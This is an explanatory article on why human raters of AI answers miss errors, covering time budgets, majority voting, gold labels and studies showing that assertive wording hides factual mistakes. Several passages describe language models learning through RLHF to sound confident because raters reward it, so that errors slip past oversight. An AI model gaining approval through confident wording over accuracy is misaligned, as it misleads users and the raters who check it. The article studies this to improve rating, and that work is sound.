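# How time limits and confident wording hide AI errors from human raters

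## What raters are asked to do and what counts as a missed error

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pay raters to judge the models' answers. Raters are also called annotators, labelers or AI trainers. Developers use the ratings to train models toward answers that people approve of and to check whether a new model is better than the last one. Ratings are less useful for both purposes when raters approve answers that contain mistakes. Mistakes are easy to miss because a model can state a false date in the same tone as a true one, looking the date up takes longer than reading it, and many raters work under time limits.

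### One task from prompt to verdict

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, gives an unusually full account of how raters produced about 40,000 comparisons of AI answers, and includes the guideline they followed. The rater sees a prompt, often with earlier turns of a conversation, and two answers from different models, averaging about 1,700 characters each. The rater must flag and skip any task that contains private data, asks for medical or legal advice, or depends on events after July 2024. Otherwise, the rater scores each answer from 1 to 5 on five scales: correctness and completeness, coherence, complexity of language, length, and overall helpfulness. The correctness scale also has several tick boxes, including "Contains incorrect information". The rater may check claims with a search engine but may not consult a chatbot. Each helpfulness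 score needs a written justification of 50 to 250 words. Finally, the rater compares the two answers on a six-step scale, from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other, or declares that neither is valid, and gives reasons in a sentence or two.

Doing this carefully takes a lot of work, and on many projects someone has decided beforehand how long it should take. The time budget is the number of minutes a client or vendor allows or pays for, which some vendors set as an "average estimated time", or AET. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union Communications Workers of America with the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews. More than half of the workers with AETs felt that these were often too short to do the task accurately. These are the workers' own accounts, and the survey did not count their errors.

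Researchers usually combine several people's ratings. Wang and colleagues had three to five people rate each pair of answers and kept the three ratings that were closest together. They averaged those three, or discarded the pair if the three were more than two points apart. This removes careless ratings, but it can also remove careful ones. Suppose four raters like the first answer and a fifth, who looked up a date and found it false, strongly prefers the second. The procedure would drop the fifth rating. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large disagreement may mean that raters overlooked something important, but agreement alone doesn't show which raters did. It is not known how often the procedure discards the rating of the one person who checked.

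The surviving verdicts then go into reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides it into four steps: raters rank outputs, designers combine the rankings, they use the result to build a reward model that can score any output, and they adjust the language model so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often. Training needs a reward model because it requires scores for far more answers than people could read. Designers commonly fit this model with the Bradley–Terry formula, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. The chance that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 then depends only on the gap between their scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, and equals 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)). If raters choose the first answer four times in five, the fitted gap is about 1.4. The formula has no separate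 term for truth, so a factual error lowers an answer's score only to the extent that raters penalize it. If they miss the error and like the writing, the wrong answer enters the data as a good example. Some newer methods train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they depend just as much on what the raters noticed.

### Who the raters are in 2026

Academic researchers often recruit crowdworkers, who take tasks one at a time from an open platform. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used the platform Prolific and admitted only native English speakers with a perfect approval record. AI developers buy much of their rating work from vendors, whose annotators are employees or contractors. Two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, supplied the more than 6,400 people who rated for NVIDIA. A third group consists of hired experts,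 such as doctors, lawyers, bankers and programmers. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish business report from Dagens PS, puts the network of one broker, Mercor, at over 100,000 professionals. It also cites Mercor's own pay figures of $12 to $25 an hour for simple tasks and $75 to $200 for licensed occupations. These groups overlap. For example, NVIDIA's science raters needed a relevant degree but also came through a vendor.

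Experts often do more than choose between two answers. The news site bianet describes contractors who write difficult prompts, evaluate a model's reasoning and grade its output. Projects may split these tasks between teams. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes a school social worker in Florida whose team of 40 writes assignments about fictional cases, while another team reviews the AI's work on them.

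A Chinese feature on the same business, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), explains why the work has moved in this direction. Chatbots trained on people's scores had become good at sounding clever but remained unreliable. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. Financial analyses and advertisements have no such test, so developers began paying professionals to create one. The feature's main subject, a writer called Katya, spent her first days at Mercor writing prompts, ideal answers to them, and exhaustive lists of what makes an answer ideal, which took several hours per task. When the client cancelled that project, she was assigned to ordinary rating, where she judged chatbot conversations on tone and whether the chatbot followed instructions, among other things. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through it in a given week.

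Human ratings are now one of three sources of reward in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes all three. Where an answer is checkable, as in mathematics and code, a program can compare it with a known solution. For open-ended work, developers increasingly use rubrics, lists of explicit criteria that a second language model (an "LLM judge") applies one by one, so the quality of the reward depends on the quality of the judge. LLM judges also do much of the evaluation now. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), four of them compared a newly trained model with its predecessor, and a small group of non-expert humans did the same as a check. Both panels favoured the new model, the LLM judges by 63.3% to 13.3% and the humans by 50.7% to 8.7%. The humans called a tie in about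 40% of cases, against 23.3% for the judges. Raters may call a tie out of caution or because they did not see the difference between the answers.

Human raters still contribute to AI training. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) lists preference selection first among the jobs that workers from data platforms do for the company. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for EU regulators, includes preference data among the material used during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's equivalent, the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), mentions data that vendors and experienced professionals created, alongside synthetic data from OpenAI's own models. Neither company gives the number of human ratings or their weight in training, so we can only guess how much of the training still depends on them. The share is probably smaller than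 it was when RLHF was the whole method; Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a field that has grown from that core into a broad suite of methods. But human judgment also affects the automated parts indirectly. People write rubrics, and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that training an LLM judge itself requires preference annotations, from either a person or another model. If a person overlooked an error at that stage, the judge may keep overlooking it at scale.

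### Counting what raters miss

A missed error is an error in the answer that the rater does not report. A false alarm is when the rater reports an error that is not there. Some studies call the approval of a wrong answer a "false positive" because the rater judged the answer correct, but it is a missed error. The miss rate is the share of real errors that raters do not report, or the share of wrong answers that they approve.

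It is tempting to judge raters by how many errors they report, and this can mislead badly. Take 100 answers of which 40 are wrong, and three invented groups of raters:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught (of 40) | 30 | 18 | 20 |
| Wrong answers missed | 10 | 22 | 20 |
| False alarms (of 60 correct answers) | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| Total reported as wrong | 34 | 34 | 21 |
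| Miss rate | 25% | 55% | 50% |
| Sensitivity (*d*′) | 2.2 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Response bias (*c*) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

Groups A and B report the same number of answers as wrong, but B misses more than twice as many errors as A. The totals match because B also reports more correct answers as wrong.

The last two rows come from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that separates how well people can tell two things apart from how willing they are to say so. Let *H* be the share of wrong answers that a group catches and *F* the share of correct answers that it wrongly flags, and let *z* convert a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Sensitivity is *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and a group that guesses scores zero. Response bias is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], which is positive for raters who are reluctant to call an answer wrong. Group C has almost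 the same miss rate as group B, but its members can tell good answers from bad about as well as group A can and object only when they are sure. More time to check might help group B, while group C may only need encouragement to speak up. A time limit could make raters less able to spot errors or more willing to approve answers they haven't checked, and the miss rate alone doesn't show which happened.

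Published results do not always allow the full calculation. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers marked a smaller share of answers as factually wrong than the researchers themselves did. This shortfall sets only a minimum for the misses, because the number of misses equals the shortfall plus the false alarms. In the table, a shortfall of 6 means 10 misses in group A, which had 4 false alarms, and 22 in group B, which had 16.

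Raters sometimes mark factual errors where there are none. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues paired some answers with the wrong prompt. This made the answers irrelevant but did not change whether their facts were true, and the instructions told raters to judge facts in absolute terms. Raters still marked more factual errors in the mismatched answers. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first and let it influence each specific judgment.

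### Three ways an error goes unreported

The rater may not notice the error. This is what people usually mean by a missed error, and time limits and confident prose should affect this case most directly.

A rater may also notice an error and still prefer the answer, which can be the right decision. NVIDIA's guideline includes a worked example about the football championship Euro 2024, which Spain won in Berlin on 14 July. One answer names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other gets the date and city right but names England. Raters should rank the first answer higher, even though it has two errors and the other has one, because the user asked who won. The verdict alone shows only that the rater chose the answer with more errors. If the rater also ticked the box for incorrect information beside that answer, the record shows that they saw the error and weighed it.

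The third possibility is that nobody asked the raters to look for errors. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark specific errors and a separate group give each answer a single score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Refusals to answer lowered that score the most, and factual errors lowered it far less. The first group had spotted the errors in this analysis, so people could detect them. The scorers may not have looked for them, or may have seen them and not cared much. A single overall score can't show which happened, and neither can any preference rating that doesn't include a separate place to mark errors.

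Extra time and a search engine can help raters only with errors they are trying to find. If the task doesn't ask raters about errors, the developer has to add that question. If raters notice an error but give it little weight, the developer has to change how much accuracy counts relative to other qualities in the guideline.

### Where the right answers come from

The table takes as given that 40 answers are wrong. In a real study, someone has to determine which answers are wrong, and their verdict on each one is called the gold label. Coyne describes two common ways to validate ratings, comparing them with labels written by the system's designers and checking whether raters agree with each other, and says the choice depends on what the ratings are for. If raters stand in for the designers, the designers' view is correct by definition, but if raters represent the public, as in a vote, there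 may be no correct answer for them to miss. The idea of a missed error makes sense when ratings are evidence about a matter of fact, and in those cases the designers can be wrong too.

Hosking and colleagues made gold labels by annotating 300 examples for each type of error. They call these "expert" labels, in quotation marks, and concede that the set is not strictly unbiased. They had written the hidden instructions that made some answers sound more assertive than others, so they knew what they were looking for. Their labels are still likely to be better than the crowd's because they took more care, but they reflect the judgment of only one small team.

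The crowdworkers agreed least on factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect) and most on refusals (0.94), as one would expect, since factual errors take work to check and refusals are obvious. High agreement is reassuring only if raters err independently, because they also agree perfectly when a smoothly written falsehood fools all of them. Automatic tests avoid this problem, but a program that compiles and prints the expected line can still fail on an input that nobody tried.

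Faulty gold labels also distort the scores of the raters measured against them. Suppose the experts overlook 10 of the 40 wrong answers. A rater who catches all 40 is scored as raising 10 false alarms, while a rater who overlooks only the same 10 as the experts gets a perfect score.

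## How a time limit turns into missed errors

A rater with half an hour for a pair of answers can look up most of the claims in them, but a rater with five minutes has to skip part of the work. The choice of what to skip depends on how long each part takes and whether anyone would notice it was missing.

### The steps of checking an answer

Take an answer that reads: "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and was the world's tallest structure until the Chrysler Building passed it in 1930, so it held the record for 51 years." To check it, a rater has to:

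1. read the question and the answer;
2. pick out the claims that could be false, here two dates, a record and a number of years;
3. find a source for each claim;
4. compare the source with the answer;
5. test the reasoning, since a conclusion can be wrong even when every fact behind it is right.

In this case both dates are right, so a rater can catch the mistake only at the last step, by subtracting 1889 from 1930 to get 41. A rater who looked up the dates and stopped there would approve a wrong answer.

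Finding a source usually takes much longer than reading it. In *PolQA* (2022), a dataset of Polish questions and the passages that answer them, annotators took an average of 75.5 seconds to search for a passage and 13.6 seconds to decide whether a given passage was correct. At those speeds, an answer with ten checkable claims would take about twelve and a half minutes to check from scratch, or a little over two minutes with the right passages supplied. These are rough estimates, since claims in chatbot answers may be easier or harder to trace than answers to Polish quiz-style questions.

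The rest of the task takes time as well. On the NVIDIA project, the two answers together run to perhaps 600 words, which take two or three minutes to read. The rater then has to fill in the scales and write the justifications before submitting. Searching for sources is not required, and the scores will look the same without it, so it is probably the first step raters drop when time is short, followed by the slow rereading needed to test an argument. This order is an inference from how long the steps take and which ones raters can skip. To confirm it, someone would have to log what raters look up under different time limits.

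Hurried raters may still look up one or two claims, presumably the ones that seem doubtful. If so, they don't look up false claims that seem ordinary.

### A simple model of the search

People make more mistakes on a given task when they have to answer sooner, a pattern psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. With more time, accuracy tends to rise quickly at first and then level off, so cutting a time limit from sixty minutes to fifty may barely reduce accuracy, while cutting it from ten to five reduces it a lot.

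Suppose a rater who has not yet found a particular error has the same small chance of finding it in each minute of checking. The chance of having found it after *t* minutes is then 1 − e^(−*kt*), where *k* measures how easy the error is to find. As an illustration, not a measured value, let *k* be 0.05 per minute, or roughly one chance in twenty each minute. A rater then finds 78% of such errors in 30 minutes, 53% in 15 and 39% in 10. Halving the time from 30 minutes to 15 more than doubles the miss rate, from 22% to 47%.

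Real errors don't all have the same *k*. If *k* is 0.5, as it might be for a glaring mistake in the first sentence, the rater finds 99% of them within 10 minutes and the limit hardly matters. If *k* is 0.01, the rater finds 10% in 10 minutes and only 26% in 30. A short time limit therefore affects which errors raters find, as well as how many. Raters still catch the obvious ones, so an audit that tests them with obvious errors can make their ratings look reliable.

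At the far end, *k* is zero for an error that the rater would never think to question. Extra minutes do nothing for those.

### More minutes or more raters

A developer who can pay for 30 minutes of rating per task could give all 30 to one rater or 10 minutes each to three. In this model, raters find 78% of the errors either way, provided the developer counts every error that any of the three reports. Each of the three misses an error with probability e^(−0.5), so all three miss it with probability e^(−1.5), which is also the probability that one rater misses it in 30 minutes.

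Developers often keep the majority verdict, though, which means at least two of the three raters have to find the same error. If each rater finds it with probability *p*, the probability that at least two do is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. For raters with 10 minutes each, this is 34%, which is lower than the 39% for one such rater alone.

| Minutes per rater | One rater | Three raters, any report counts | Three raters, majority vote |
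|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 78% | 34% |
| 15 | 53% | 89% | 54% |
| 30 | 78% | 99% | 87% |

Voting improves on the individual only when each voter is more likely than not to find the error. With *k* at 0.05, a voter needs about 14 minutes to reach that point. With less time, voting mostly overrules the person who found something. NVIDIA's rule of keeping the three closest ratings raises the same concern.

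Splitting the time among raters also reduces the total time for checking, which the table doesn't account for, because every rater has to read the task first. If reading takes four minutes, one rater with 30 minutes has 26 left for checking and finds 73% of the errors. Three raters with 10 minutes each have 18 left in total and find only 59%, even when every report counts.

The point of a majority vote is to limit false alarms. Suppose each rater wrongly reports an error in one correct answer out of ten. If one report is enough to reject an answer, three raters will wrongly reject 27% of the correct answers, against about 3% under a majority vote. A developer who wants the high detection rate without the false alarms could count every report but ask raters to attach the passage that proves the error, and have a second person check the passage. Going by the PolQA timings, this check might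 take well under a minute.

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) at Google Research simulated how best to divide a fixed number of ratings between more items and more raters per item, using real ratings of material such as toxic comments and unsafe chatbot conversations. The usual three to five raters per item were often too few, and capturing the range of opinion often took more than ten. Rating more items was better if the aim was only to check whether a model agreed with the majority. The simulation did not vary the minutes per rater, and it used the crowd's own ratings as the reference, so it could not reveal errors that the whole crowd overlooked.

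The arithmetic above also assumes that raters miss errors independently of one another. If a third of the errors get past everybody because they sound right, no number of raters can find more than 67% of all the errors. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) gives an example of people being swayed in the same direction. In the study, 410 crowdworkers assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations, five people to an excerpt, and a theme counted if three of the five chose it. When the crowdworkers could see themes that a language model had suggested, the three-of-five labels moved toward the model's. Voting didn't prevent this because all five had seen the same suggestions. The task was subjective, so the shifts can't be proven to be errors.

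### Forty-five seconds against no limit

The clearest evidence of harm from a time limit comes from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a test of reading comprehension. Pang and colleagues wanted questions that people could not answer by skimming, so they tried every question on crowdworkers under a time limit, a step they call "speed validation". Each question had four options and concerned a story or article of up to 6,000 words. Workers first read the question and options with no time limit. They then saw the text for 40 seconds, long enough to skim or run a keyword search, and had five more seconds to choose an answer after it disappeared.

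Hurried workers chose the right option 48.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Workers from the same pool who read the whole text first, with no time limit, matched the gold label 91.2% of the time. Both groups answered the same questions, so differences in question difficulty cannot explain the gap.

Other factors can explain part of the gap between hurried and unhurried workers. The question writers earned a bonus for each question that most hurried workers got wrong and unhurried workers got right, so the questions were designed to be hard to answer quickly. The unhurried workers' answers also helped decide the gold labels, which inflates their measured accuracy. This second problem looks minor, because Pang and colleagues later had three new people answer each of 367 questions, and the majority answer was right on 93.5% of them.

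Voting did little to correct the hurried workers' errors. Five workers answered each question, and most of the five were wrong on 49.9% of the questions in the final dataset. So a majority of five was right about as often as one worker. The search model gives the same result when each voter has about an even chance of being right.

Hurried workers still did well on some questions. As an attention check, Pang and colleagues mixed in a few that a worker could answer quickly, for instance by searching the text for a quotation to see who spoke it. Hurried workers got 83.8% of those right. They also improved with practice on the ordinary questions, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they became better at choosing search terms. Workers can find a phrase in forty-five seconds, but that isn't enough time to work out why a character behaved as she did over twenty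 pages.

### When a different limit changes nothing

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used the same kind of texts but cut the options to two and allowed 90 seconds. Some of the 194 crowdworkers saw only the text. Others also saw short quotations that hired writers had chosen to support each option, and a third condition added a written argument for each option. About half the questions had a wrong option that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, workers were right 68.0% of the time with only the text, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with both quotations and arguments.

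The quotations helped even though half of them supported the wrong option, which fits the idea that finding the relevant passage takes the most time. More time helped much less. In a pilot with a smaller group, Parrish and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds.

This does not show that time limits are harmless. A text of 5,000 words takes around twenty minutes to read, so workers have to skim whether they have 60 seconds or 120. Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that even 120 seconds may have been too short. They also raised the limit from one round to the next, which mixes its effect with that of practice. In the main experiment, most people answered before the 90 seconds were up, so the limit did not constrain them. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about the choice between five minutes and thirty.

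The strongest counter-evidence comes from research on search engines. *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues, 2016) had crowdworkers judge how relevant news articles were to a search topic, and concluded that limiting the time improved the judgments, with the best results at 25 to 30 seconds per article. Maddalena's doctoral thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, gives a fuller account that lets readers see where the improvement came from. It uses Cohen's kappa to measure agreement with earlier four-level judgments by trained students, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

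| | US workers | Indian workers |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| At most 15 seconds, may answer sooner | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Exactly 30 seconds, may not answer sooner | 0.61 | 0.50 |

A maximum of 15 seconds did no visible harm. US workers did better when the article stayed on the screen for exactly 30 seconds and they could not answer until it disappeared. But with no time limit, half the workers gave their verdict within about 13 seconds, so the 30-second rule made most people look for longer than they would have chosen to. The improvement may come more from the minimum viewing time than from the maximum.

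Maddalena also tested with real people whether it is better to have more workers or give each one more time. Each article received a total of 150 seconds of viewing, divided in ten ways, from 25 workers with 6 seconds each to 3 workers with 50. Among US workers, agreement was 0.54 with 25 workers, 0.61 with 5 workers at 30 seconds each, and 0.48 with 3 workers. Among Indian workers, it was 0.38, 0.50 and 0.49. So a moderate number of people with enough time did best, or close to it. However, the results varied erratically between neighbouring time limits and came from only five topics, so the exact optimum is unreliable. Agreement was lowest on the two most technical topics, carbon monoxide poisoning and eye damage from ultraviolet light. Maddalena takes this as a sign that time limits suit general topics better.

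### Labels at ten images a second

Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) pushed speed much further in *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*. They showed crowdworkers each image for a tenth of a second and asked them to press the space bar whenever they saw a target, such as a dog or a person on a motorcycle. They told the workers that nobody would catch everything. They then compared the combined responses of five such workers with those of three who worked at their own pace, taking 1.7 seconds per image.

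In both groups, 97% of the images people marked were correct, but the self-paced group found 96% of the target images and the hurried group found only 81%. The miss rate thus rose from 4% to 19% without a large increase in false alarms that would have revealed the problem. Each target made up 500 of the 10,000 images, which puts sensitivity (*d*′) at about 4.7 for the self-paced group and 3.9 for the hurried one, so hurrying made people worse at telling the images apart, not just more hesitant to mark them.

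Using ten hurried workers per image brought the share back to 96%, while still taking a fifth of the usual labour. This doesn't contradict the search model's prediction about voting, because Krishna and colleagues added up the evidence from every key press instead of taking a vote. An image that only some workers caught could therefore still score highly. This is close to counting an image as caught if any worker reports it, and it works here because false alarms were rare.

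The researchers then asked workers to press the key when there was *no* dog. At the same speed, workers caught only 31% of the dogless images, compared with 94% when they looked for dogs. To reach 90%, the researchers had to slow the stream to half a second per image. A person can recognise a dog at a glance but has to search the whole picture to be sure that there isn't one. Of the images that workers overlooked, 72% were atypical of their category, so workers were more likely to miss a rare breed of dog than a dalmatian.

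The method also worked less well on more demanding material. The hurried workers found 74% of the pictures of people eating breakfast, compared with 89% at their own pace. They found 81% of the short articles on a given topic when each was shown for 2 seconds, compared with 94% at the 14 seconds people normally took.

### Why recorded times mislead

In all four of these projects, the researchers set the time limits. Rating platforms more often have records of how long people happened to take, which are a poor guide to whether more time improves accuracy because harder items can take longer. Suppose raters spend 5 minutes on easy items and get 90% right, and spend 15 minutes on hard items and get 60% right. Slow work looks worse than fast work in these records, but every one of these raters might do even worse with less time.

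In the experiment by Parrish and colleagues, workers who had only the text took longer than workers with quotations, a median of 69 seconds against 54, and were less accurate because their version of the task was harder. Within each condition, workers who spent more time on average were no more accurate. Maddalena likewise found no correlation between how long workers chose to spend on an article and their agreement with the reference judgments. Even so, the quickest workers did poorly, and the best judgments came mostly from people who took between 5 and 25 seconds. A correlation can miss this kind of pattern, in which accuracy rises with time and then falls.

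Raters may also spend extra time on something other than checking. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, crowdworkers who saw a model's suggestions took longer than those who worked unaided (78 seconds per excerpt against 54 in one comparison), but they still moved toward the suggestions. Part of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. A developer who saw only the longer times might think these crowdworkers had worked more independently.

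To measure how a time limit affects raters, a researcher has to assign the limits at random, use the same answers under each limit, and score the raters' judgments against gold labels made without time pressure. Results from stories, news articles and photographs can suggest what would happen with AI answers, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

### Which rating tasks tolerate haste

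A rater can see within seconds that an answer refuses the request, is in the wrong language, or is a paragraph when the user asked for a table. These errors are like the dogs in the image stream, so raters should miss few of them even under a tight time limit.

Nothing on the screen marks a wrong date as wrong, so whether a hurried rater catches it depends largely on whether the source is at hand. With the right passage beside the answer, the comparison may take 15 seconds. Without it, the rater has to search or trust the answer. A rater can catch a contradiction between the second paragraph and the ninth without a source, but only by reading both and remembering the second, so the task resembles the questions that hurried readers got wrong in *QuALITY*. Omissions are probably even harder to catch. If a medical answer leaves out a dangerous drug interaction, the rater has no sentence to react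 to and has to know, or find out, what should be there.

Approving an answer also takes more work than rejecting it. A rater can reject an answer after proving one error, which may happen in the first minute, but has to check every claim before honestly saying that there are no errors. If time runs out halfway, most forms still require a verdict, and a rater who has found nothing so far will tend to approve. Unless raters can mark claims as unchecked, the developer receives the same score from this rater as from one who checked everything.

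## How confident wording lowers error detection

A rater who has time to look up only two claims out of ten is more likely to check "I think the bridge opened around 1932" than "The bridge opened in 1932," even if both are equally wrong. Confident wording could therefore steer raters away from checking false claims, making them worse at telling wrong answers from right ones (lower sensitivity). It could also make raters who half suspect a mistake more reluctant to report it (a change in response bias).

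### Answers made to sound sure or unsure

Hosking and colleagues tested this with crowdworkers doing ordinary rating work. They started with 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, written by language models or people, and collected 4,440 judgments, including quality checks. Factual errors had little effect on overall scores, and raters marked more factual errors in answers paired with the wrong prompt. They also marked 8.3% of the human-written texts as factually wrong, compared with 4.2% to 6.9% for the four models. Without gold labels, nobody could tell whether the human writers had made more mistakes or the models' mistakes were harder to see.

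Good impressions may lead raters to overlook real errors, if bad impressions lead them to report false ones. To test this, Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 new answers with five models and collected another 7,200 judgments. Hidden instructions told the models to sound authoritative and knowledgeable in some answers, and cautious and unfamiliar with the topic in others. Two more instructions asked for simple or complex language, and a baseline group had no style instruction. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, a second gave overall scores, and a third rated how assertive and complex each answer was. The third group's ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked.

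The researchers' own labels for about 300 answers served as the reference. The results for factual errors, leaving out answers in which the model refused the request, were:

| Hidden instruction | Answers crowdworkers marked as wrong | Answers researchers marked as wrong | Lowest possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |
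| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 80% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 76% |

The last column assumes that the crowdworkers raised no false alarms, so the true miss rates may be higher. By the researchers' count, assertive answers had twice as many factual errors as cautious ones, but crowdworkers reported less than a third as many. Complex language made little difference.

Raters had the same trouble with answers that misrepresented the request, such as a summary that changed a detail of the news article. They marked this error in 8.5% of the cautious answers and 2.6% of the assertive ones, while the researchers found it in 14.6% and 19.3%. Raters didn't need a search engine to catch these errors, because the article was on the screen, so a lack of time to search can't be the whole explanation.

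### What the comparison leaves open

The table shows that crowdworkers missed at least nine in ten of the factual errors that the researchers found in assertive answers. It is less clear that they missed a smaller share in cautious answers, because the study published error rates but not how many of the crowdworkers' reports were right. If six of every seven reports about cautious answers were false alarms, crowdworkers would have caught only about 8% of the real errors in those answers, compared with at most about 9% in assertive ones. They would also have wrongly marked about 7% of the correct cautious answers, which is possible if the cautious tone made a poor impression. Either way, tone affected the verdicts, but the size of its effect on missed errors is uncertain.

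The hidden instructions also changed what the answers said. Asked how to make sloe gin, one model under the cautious instruction replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make regular gin instead. Under the assertive instruction, it gave a recipe. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be false. The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. With refusals left out, the remaining cautious answers may be to easier questions.

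The researchers labelled only a small number of answers for each instruction. Their percentages are consistent with 6 wrong answers out of 48 in the cautious group and 14 out of 57 in the assertive group. With samples this small, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 25% for the cautious group and from 15% to 37% for the assertive group, so the two rates may not differ much. The researchers' expectations could also have made them search harder for errors in the assertive answers.

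The crowdworkers' percentages come from combined verdicts, which probably understate how often individual raters noticed errors. In the first study, four people judged each answer and the majority verdict counted, with a tie scored as half an error. The second study used a similar setup. If four raters each have an independent 30% chance of catching an error, the first study's scoring would count only 22% of errors as caught. If each has a 20% chance, it would count 10%. Some of the people who judged the assertive answers may therefore have noticed errors and been outvoted.

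Hosking and colleagues did not vary the time available, but their pay figures suggest that people worked fast. Crowdworkers were paid £0.60 to check a pair of answers for errors, and median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than about 2.8 minutes. In that time, raters had to read the prompt and both answers and check each answer for seven kinds of error. The instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but at the speed of the annotators in *PolQA*, two searches would have taken nearly all of that time. If raters had worked more slowly, they might have missed far fewer errors, and tone might have had a smaller effect. The models also date from 2023, and newer models may make mistakes that are fewer but harder to find.

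### Why people trust a confident speaker

People tend to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser's estimates were reasonably accurate, while the other's were too extreme. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. Two of the experiments also examined whether confidence affected how knowledgeable the advisers seemed, and both found that it did.

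Small changes in wording are enough to convey confidence. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people estimated the probabilities a speaker meant by 14 expressions of uncertainty. They could not verify the speaker's statements, so they had only the wording to go on. On average, they gave higher probabilities for more confident expressions.

Confidence can make a speaker less credible when listeners discover a mistake. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, studied how college students judged witnesses. According to The Psychologist, two witnesses in one of the experiments testified about a car accident, and participants at first believed the confident one more. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found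 the unconfident one more credible.

A rater is usually in the position of those participants before they learned about the mistakes. The rater often sees an answer once, may not know which model wrote it, and may never find out whether an earlier verdict was right. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people rely on confidence when they have no other information, and stop doing so when they learn how well a speaker's confidence matches the facts. If this applies to AI answers, checking one confident claim could help a rater judge the rest of the answer, because finding it false is a reason to distrust the other claims, even those that sound certain.

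### How much a hedge is worth

Relying on confidence makes sense when confident statements are more often true. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) cite an earlier study in which people's confidence in each answer correlated, on average, at 0.48 with whether the answer was right. It is therefore useful to know which answers a person hesitates over.

A speaker's confidence becomes less informative when something other than knowledge raises it. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how a police officer might tell a hesitant witness that they had picked the right suspect. The witness would then sound more certain the next time, although their memory had not improved. RLHF could have a similar effect on a language model if raters reward answers for sounding sure.

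*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how well hedges such as "I'm not certain" indicate errors in models' answers. Models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2% of the time. These figures put the overall error rate at about 44%, which is this high partly because many questions left out necessary context. Seeing a hedge should therefore raise a rater's estimate of the chance of an error from 44% to 64%, but seeing none should lower it only to 40%.

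A hurried rater can reasonably check hedged answers first. But it is a mistake to treat unhedged answers as already checked, because three quarters of the wrong answers in this data had no hedge.

### Changing only the wording

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of tone from that of content. They took explanations in which a model judged whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable, and planted an error in most of them. They then randomly assigned each explanation hedged, neutral or confident wording, replacing words such as "might" with words such as "definitely" without changing the argument. Each of 800 people saw one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. Park and colleagues call them users, but they were paid Mechanical Turk workers answering a question close to the one raters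 face.

Of the people who read a hedged explanation, 50.4% reported an error, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 40.5% for confident wording. These averages include explanations without a planted error, in which 15.5% of people still reported one. The drop under confident wording could therefore come from fewer false alarms, more missed errors, or both.

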